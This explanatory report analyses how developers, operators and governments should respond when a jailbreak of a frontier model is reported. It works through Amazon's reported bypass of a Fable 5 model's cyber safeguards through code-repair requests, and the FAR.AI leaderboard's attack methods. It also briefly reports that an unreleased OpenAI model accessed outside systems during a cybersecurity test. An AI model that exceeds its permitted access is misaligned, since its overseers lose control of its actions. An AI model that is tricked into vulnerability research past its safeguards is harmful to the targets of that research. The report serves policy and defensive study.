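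Moonshot has a stronger reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to accept this drawback. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so people can run it on their own machines, where Moonshot can't retrain a classifier or close an account. Leaving material out of the model before release is the only safeguard that comes with every copy, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the material back in. But removal is far too slow a response to a particular jailbreak report, because it has to happen before or during the training of the next model.

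Anthropic has tried related methods. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities in Opus 4.7. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Those skills stayed roughly at the level of Opus 5.5, and Anthropic says related abilities such as agentic coding did not suffer. If that is right, a developer can hold back some skills without much damage to related ones. Cybersecurity may be a harder case, because attacking and repairing a program both involve finding flaws. Anthropic evidently did not rely on this method for cybersecurity, since it described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

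### Can anyone fix this without harming defenders?

Moussouris argued on Luta Security's site in June that all such repairs were misguided for the Amazon technique, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She wrote that the prompts had succeeded because they were defensive requests, so any change that stops them must also take something away from defenders. Attackers would lose very little, she argued, because foreign and open-weight models can do the same work and American export controls do not cover them.

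The June classifier is a partial counterexample. If Anthropic's figure is right, the company blocked the reported technique within three weeks. Whether that is a meaningful fix depends on how well the classifier handles reworded versions and harder code, and Anthropic has published no results on either. She also predicted that a repair would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic admits that it did.

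In July she replied on Luta Security's site that defenders were still moving more slowly than attackers because Fable 5 now sent routine coding and debugging to a weaker model. She added that every American developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out for export controls. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. To support the point about cost, she cited Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which had refused too many harmless queries to be practical. That evidence was out of date because Anthropic had later built classifiers that were far cheaper to run and more precise, though the ones on Fable 5 cover much more than those did.

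Anthropic's later releases show how long the problem lasted.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Reported change in cybersecurity blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 with the retrained classifier | More blocks in routine coding, no figure |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer per Claude Code session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer than Fable 5.1, in early testing |

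If both reductions applied to the same work, Fable 5.2 would block about 16 requests for every 100 that Fable 5 had blocked. This is a rough estimate, because the September figure covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the November figure covers two other products as well. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that the company defined its "improved" safeguards as ones that users were less likely to trigger. A developer could do that by making the classifier more accurate or by letting more requests through.

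Part of the September reduction came from Anthropic changing its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Under the new rules, Amazon's researchers could have asked for a security review directly and would have had little reason to ask for repairs instead. This change supports Moussouris's position more than anything in the June fix does, because after less than three months Anthropic decided that the public model should do much of the work the bypass had unlocked.

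But Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to an Opus model. Anthropic was able to cut its blocks by more than half while keeping these restrictions, which suggests that finding flaws and exploiting them are easier to separate than her argument implies. Test scripts remain the hard case, because a script that tests a repair by attacking the program is itself an exploit.

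For that kind of work, developers increasingly vet the user instead of screening the prompt. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the higher tier of its vetted access programme. On OpenAI's internal test of requests involving exploit chains and similar high-risk work, it completed 95%, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The gap is a reasonable measure of how much help unvetted professionals can't get.

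Moussouris had objected that most organisations in need of help would never qualify for such access. Anthropic now partly addresses this by letting Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, even if they have not joined the verification programme. They get the stronger model's help with repairs but cannot give it arbitrary requests. A small hospital or volunteer software project without an Enterprise plan still has to use Fable.

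## When should one documented jailbreak lead to restricted access?

When Amazon's report reached Washington in June 2026, nobody had a written rule for how to respond. The government barred foreign users from Fable 5, which in practice shut out everyone, while Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. Such a rule has to be usable on the day a report arrives, before anyone has finished checking it.

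### The case for restricting at once

The tests in a jailbreak report may cover only a small part of what the technique can do. Amazon's researchers tested their jailbreak only on flaws they already knew about, and nobody has published a test of the same wording on harder code.

People can also combine working techniques into stronger attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, building attacks from 67 known techniques. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the attacks that software assembled at random were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those an experienced tester assembled from techniques with a good record. The same tester had no success against Fable 5, so this is a bigger worry for weakly defended models.

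The model behind the safeguards may also be unusually dangerous. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so if those safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account would have that ability.

Even specialists can underestimate what a model could do without its safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had not expected any model released in 2026 to break into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be at risk.

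Finally, the facts are uncertain at first. Anthropic did not mention the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report until 18 days after its first statement. A provider that restricts a model by mistake can restore access, but it can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already copied. This is a good reason to restrict access before the investigation ends, provided the investigation is short, because the argument gets weaker with every day that legitimate users wait.

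### The case against

If providers took a model offline whenever someone found one narrow jailbreak, hardly any model would stay online. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it tested. For some models, the time this took experts rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which is a big improvement but still within a working day. Those were universal jailbreaks, and narrow ones are generally easier to find.

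Anthropic argued in June that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. David Sacks said Anthropic could have kept the model online by fixing the bypass, so the government may only have wanted a repair. But repairs take time, and new jailbreaks keep appearing. If outsiders found one a month and each repair took 18 days, as the June repair did, the model would be offline about 60% of the time.

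Such a rule would also discourage reporting. AI Frontiers argues that developers already have an incentive to play down the severity of outside findings. If any confirmed finding could cost a developer weeks of revenue, that incentive would be much stronger, and a rival could do a lot of damage with a single report.

The loss to users can also be large. Anthropic said in June that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom were presumably not looking for software flaws. Security teams lost a tool they wanted, and the critics said attackers could switch to another model.

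### Can attackers simply use another model?

The best public evidence on this point comes from FAR.AI, which tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-built ones, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-built attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
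|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The figure for the last two models is a statistical lower limit because FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak of either.

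The results support the critics up to a point. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June, when Fable 5 was still offline. An attacker who had lost access to Fable 5 could have switched that week to Gemini, a public model that was much easier to jailbreak, so restricting only Fable 5 would not have stopped them.

But the replacement model also has to be good enough for the job. FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed, not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A jailbroken Grok 4.5 may work well for routine flaw-finding but poorly for the work that only the strongest models can do, which is what worried officials. A small gap in the most capable model's safeguards could matter more than hundreds of gaps in a weaker model's.

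The critics' argument also applies to defenders. If Opus 4.8 can do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, a security team that falls back on Opus 4.8 loses little for that kind of work. Defenders lose more on hard problems, where Fable 5 is better, but attackers would also have the most trouble replacing it there. Attackers still have a slight advantage because they can jailbreak a rival model, which a law-abiding company usually can't do.

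The replacement argument is therefore a strong objection to restricting Fable 5 over what Amazon's researchers obtained, but a much weaker objection to restricting it over what they might have obtained with harder code.

### Why a clean result does not rule out narrow jailbreaks

FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain, or 54 of 72.

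To save money, FAR.AI filters the attacks before that final test. It tries each attack on eight requests in a domain and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. It then tests the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and each must succeed on at least half. An attack that reliably unlocked only one kind of cyberattack would normally fail the filter and be left out of the published totals.

Grading errors make the threshold even stricter. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 11.4% of the cybersecurity successes that human graders identified. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 60 of the 72 requests would score about 53 and fall just short of the threshold.

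The choice of requests matters even more for a case like Amazon's. FAR.AI wanted answers that were clearly dangerous, so it deliberately avoided requests that someone could reword to be harmless. "Fix this code" is useful as a bypass because the work can be harmless. FAR.AI also sent the models chat messages rather than letting them work through a codebase as agents. Its tests could not have found the Amazon technique, even if Anthropic had never patched it.

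FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the UK institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have blocked the institute's technique before FAR.AI's test, but FAR.AI's method could also miss that kind of attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a clean result as "not a certificate of safety".

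A government could reasonably use the leaderboard to decide which models need attention first, but it should not dismiss a documented narrow jailbreak just because the model did well on it.

### A decision in four steps

A better rule than "always restrict" or "never restrict" would ask about the particular jailbreak:

1. How much harm does the jailbreak add while access stays open, compared with what attackers can already do?
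2. How long will a fix take?
3. How much do legitimate users lose during that time?
4. Would a partial restriction prevent most of the harm at a lower cost?

A simple formula shows how the answers fit together:

net benefit = t × (a × h − b × L) − F

Here h is the expected added harm per day, L is the daily loss to legitimate users if the whole model goes offline, and t is the number of days until a fix. A restriction prevents a share a of the harm and causes a share b of that loss. F is the one-off loss it causes, such as the work customers do to move to another model and back.

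The numbers below are invented. A complete shutdown causes a loss of 10 points a day for the ten days the fix takes, plus a one-off loss of 100 points. The partial restriction prevents 90% of the harm, causes 10% of the daily loss and has no one-off loss. Leaving access open scores zero.

| Jailbreak | Expected added harm per day | Complete shutdown | Partial restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as minor | 0.1 | −199 | −9 |
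| Probably minor, but with a 2% chance of adding 1,000 points a day | About 20 | +1 | +171 |
| Confirmed as grave | 50 | +300 | +440 |

The middle row roughly describes the situation on the day a report arrives. The main argument for acting at once is that even a small chance of something terrible makes some restriction worthwhile. But the benefits of a complete shutdown barely match its harms, while a partial restriction does much better. If a test then rules out the terrible possibility, the case moves to the top row and the provider should lift the restriction. A provider that restricts access because of uncertainty should therefore plan a test and set a date for it.

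The time to a fix matters mainly because restricting access causes a one-off disruption. If the developer could fix the grave jailbreak in two days, a complete shutdown would score −20, because the disruption would outweigh two days of protection.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a partial restriction stops 90% of the harm. In the grave case, a partial restriction is better than a complete shutdown only if it stops more than 62% of the harm. Harm and loss also have no common unit, so nobody could calculate a real decision this way. The formula is more useful for finding out which fact two sides disagree about.

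### Applying it to a minor jailbreak

If a developer has confirmed that a jailbreak unlocks only work that other models already do, as Anthropic concluded about the Amazon technique, the jailbreak adds almost no harm. Any noticeable loss to users from restricting access would outweigh that harm. The developer should record the finding, watch for more serious uses of the same wording, and fix the weakness if it can do so without blocking much legitimate work.

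On 12 June, officials did not yet accept that the technique was minor, so the middle row describes their position more fairly. A partial restriction was probably possible. Anthropic already had a system for sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have sent all programming requests there while it tested the technique on harder code. Programmers would have had a weaker model for a while, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. No public account shows whether either side proposed this.

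The export directive was written as a partial restriction, but it became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A partial restriction works only if the provider can enforce the distinction it depends on. Anthropic can tell a programming request from a cooking question fairly well. It also knows which organisations have access to Mythos 5, so the government could restore that model to selected users on 26 June.

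### Applying it to a narrow jailbreak that exposes a grave flaw

A jailbreak as narrow as the minor one could still add enormous harm. For example, it might work only on one piece of software that runs on millions of servers, but get the model to find an unknown, easily exploited flaw in it.

The AI provider can block questions about the vulnerable software, perhaps within hours. The software's maintainers also have to write a patch, and thousands of organisations then have to install it, which may take months. The danger remains until most of them have installed it, so the provider should notify the maintainers immediately and keep its block in place until then.

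A partial restriction should be effective if the technique works only for requests about one program. The provider can send every request that involves that program to a weaker model, after checking that the weaker model can't find the flaw too. The provider can also search its stored traffic for anyone who has already used the technique. The restriction will hinder some defenders who want help with the program, so the provider might exempt the program's maintainers and a few vetted security teams.

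A complete shutdown makes sense if the technique is public, the provider can't block it reliably, and the same wording might work on other software. It makes little sense once a working exploit is circulating, because attackers no longer need the model but defenders may need it to find and repair affected systems. Publicly withdrawing a model could also alert attackers that there is something worth looking for.

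The breadth of a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to whether to restrict access. It is more useful for choosing the restriction, since providers can more easily block a narrow technique without blocking other uses.

### What developers' safety frameworks require

Leading developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities that mostly cover whether to train or release a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stricter safeguards and a follow-up assessment before the company could deploy a model beyond the relevant threshold.

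Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version had no checkpoint before release and had dropped the measures that kept Anthropic practically able to pause or restrict a model. He worried that the company might not be ready to do so when it needed to. In June, Anthropic took two models offline within hours, which partly addresses his concern, but it acted under a government order rather than its own policy.

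Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, governance, and risk reports and their external review. Anthropic made more specific promises about jailbreaks in its redeployment post of 30 June. It promised to share its new safeguards with officials for independent testing, in addition to the quick mitigations and government notice mentioned earlier. It did not promise in the post to suspend a model over a jailbreak of any severity.

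The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI judges those risks by estimating how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. A serious jailbreak after release should raise that estimate, because it would show that the safeguards were weaker than OpenAI had assumed. But OpenAI decides how weak the safeguards can be before the risks no longer count as "sufficiently minimised".

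eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was preparing a new version of that framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold, the level above High. So OpenAI has been willing to stop major work, though in response to a failure to contain a model and not a jailbreak by a user.

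OpenAI responded more mildly when jailbreak resistance weakened. It reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that resistance had got worse and that it had adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests. It released them with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. This is consistent with how Anthropic treated the Amazon report. Both companies treat a gap in the safeguards as something to repair, and withdrawal as a last resort.

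### What operators could do

In June, Anthropic switched the model off for all cloud platforms and other operators, which left them little to decide. The Miami Herald reported that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the cutoff affected AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon had helped start the process that led to the cutoff, and its own customers lost access to the model as a result.

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so businesses that had built on Fable 5 could move to another Claude model. At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court instead. Customers who bought access through a cloud platform also had to wait for that platform to restore it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the model returned first to Anthropic's own products, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow.

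Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, set out the company's position in a post, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, as Fable 5 was about to return. She wrote that AWS and its partners agreed that the safeguards' most important aim was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections, and that the result gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities.

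Herzog's standard is close to the first of the four steps because it concerns what an attacker gains, not whether a bypass exists. Shallow flaw-finding like that in the Amazon report would probably pass it. But her post does not mention that report or explain when AWS would decide on its own to stop offering a model. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework covers models that Amazon develops, so it would not determine when AWS should stop offering Claude.

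Operators do control some conditions of access. When Fable 5 launched, AWS required customers to agree to share data with the model's provider before using it on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models. When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic had made it a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access on every platform that offers it. These rules make a partial restriction more practical, because a provider that knows more about its customers can cut off some and keep serving the rest.

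An operator that withdraws a model on its own protects only its own platform, but this can still be worthwhile if it has connected the model to something sensitive. A hospital whose AI agent can change patient records might reasonably switch off an affected model on the day of a report, even if the same jailbreak would do little harm in a public chatbot. To do so without interrupting its work, the hospital needs a second model that it has already tested.

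### Who may decide?

The US government can restrict a model through export controls, as it did by letter in June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls in this way in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*. A jailbreak can help to support either of the letter's two legal grounds, but neither specifies how serious the jailbreak must be.

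President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the directive (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order sets a threshold based on capability. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

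Under this test, a model's status depends on what it can do, regardless of how good its safeguards are. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, but its text gives the clearinghouse no role in receiving jailbreak reports or approving models.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the Commerce Department relied on separate export powers for the June directive, and Anthropic needed official approval to bring Fable 5 back. Developers therefore faced a voluntary process before release and a compulsory one afterwards, with no published standard connecting the two.

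The details of the voluntary process might have supplied one, but they were not public. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60 days ended, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

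The companies agreed on dates in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
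| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies have also not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could judge the same jailbreak differently.

None of the accord's four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets a threshold for jailbreaks. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and to make sure the models do not break into systems "in unintended ways". That wording better fits a model acting on its own than a user tricking one into helping. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to Claude, did not sign the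 accord.

Under the published terms of the export powers, the executive order and the accord, officials can still restrict a model after one jailbreak, but developers can't find out in advance which jailbreaks would lead them to do so. In June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Congress would have to write such a law. In the meantime, the companies could include a threshold for jailbreaks in the internal standards they have promised by 31 January, though the accord does not require them to include one or to publish it.
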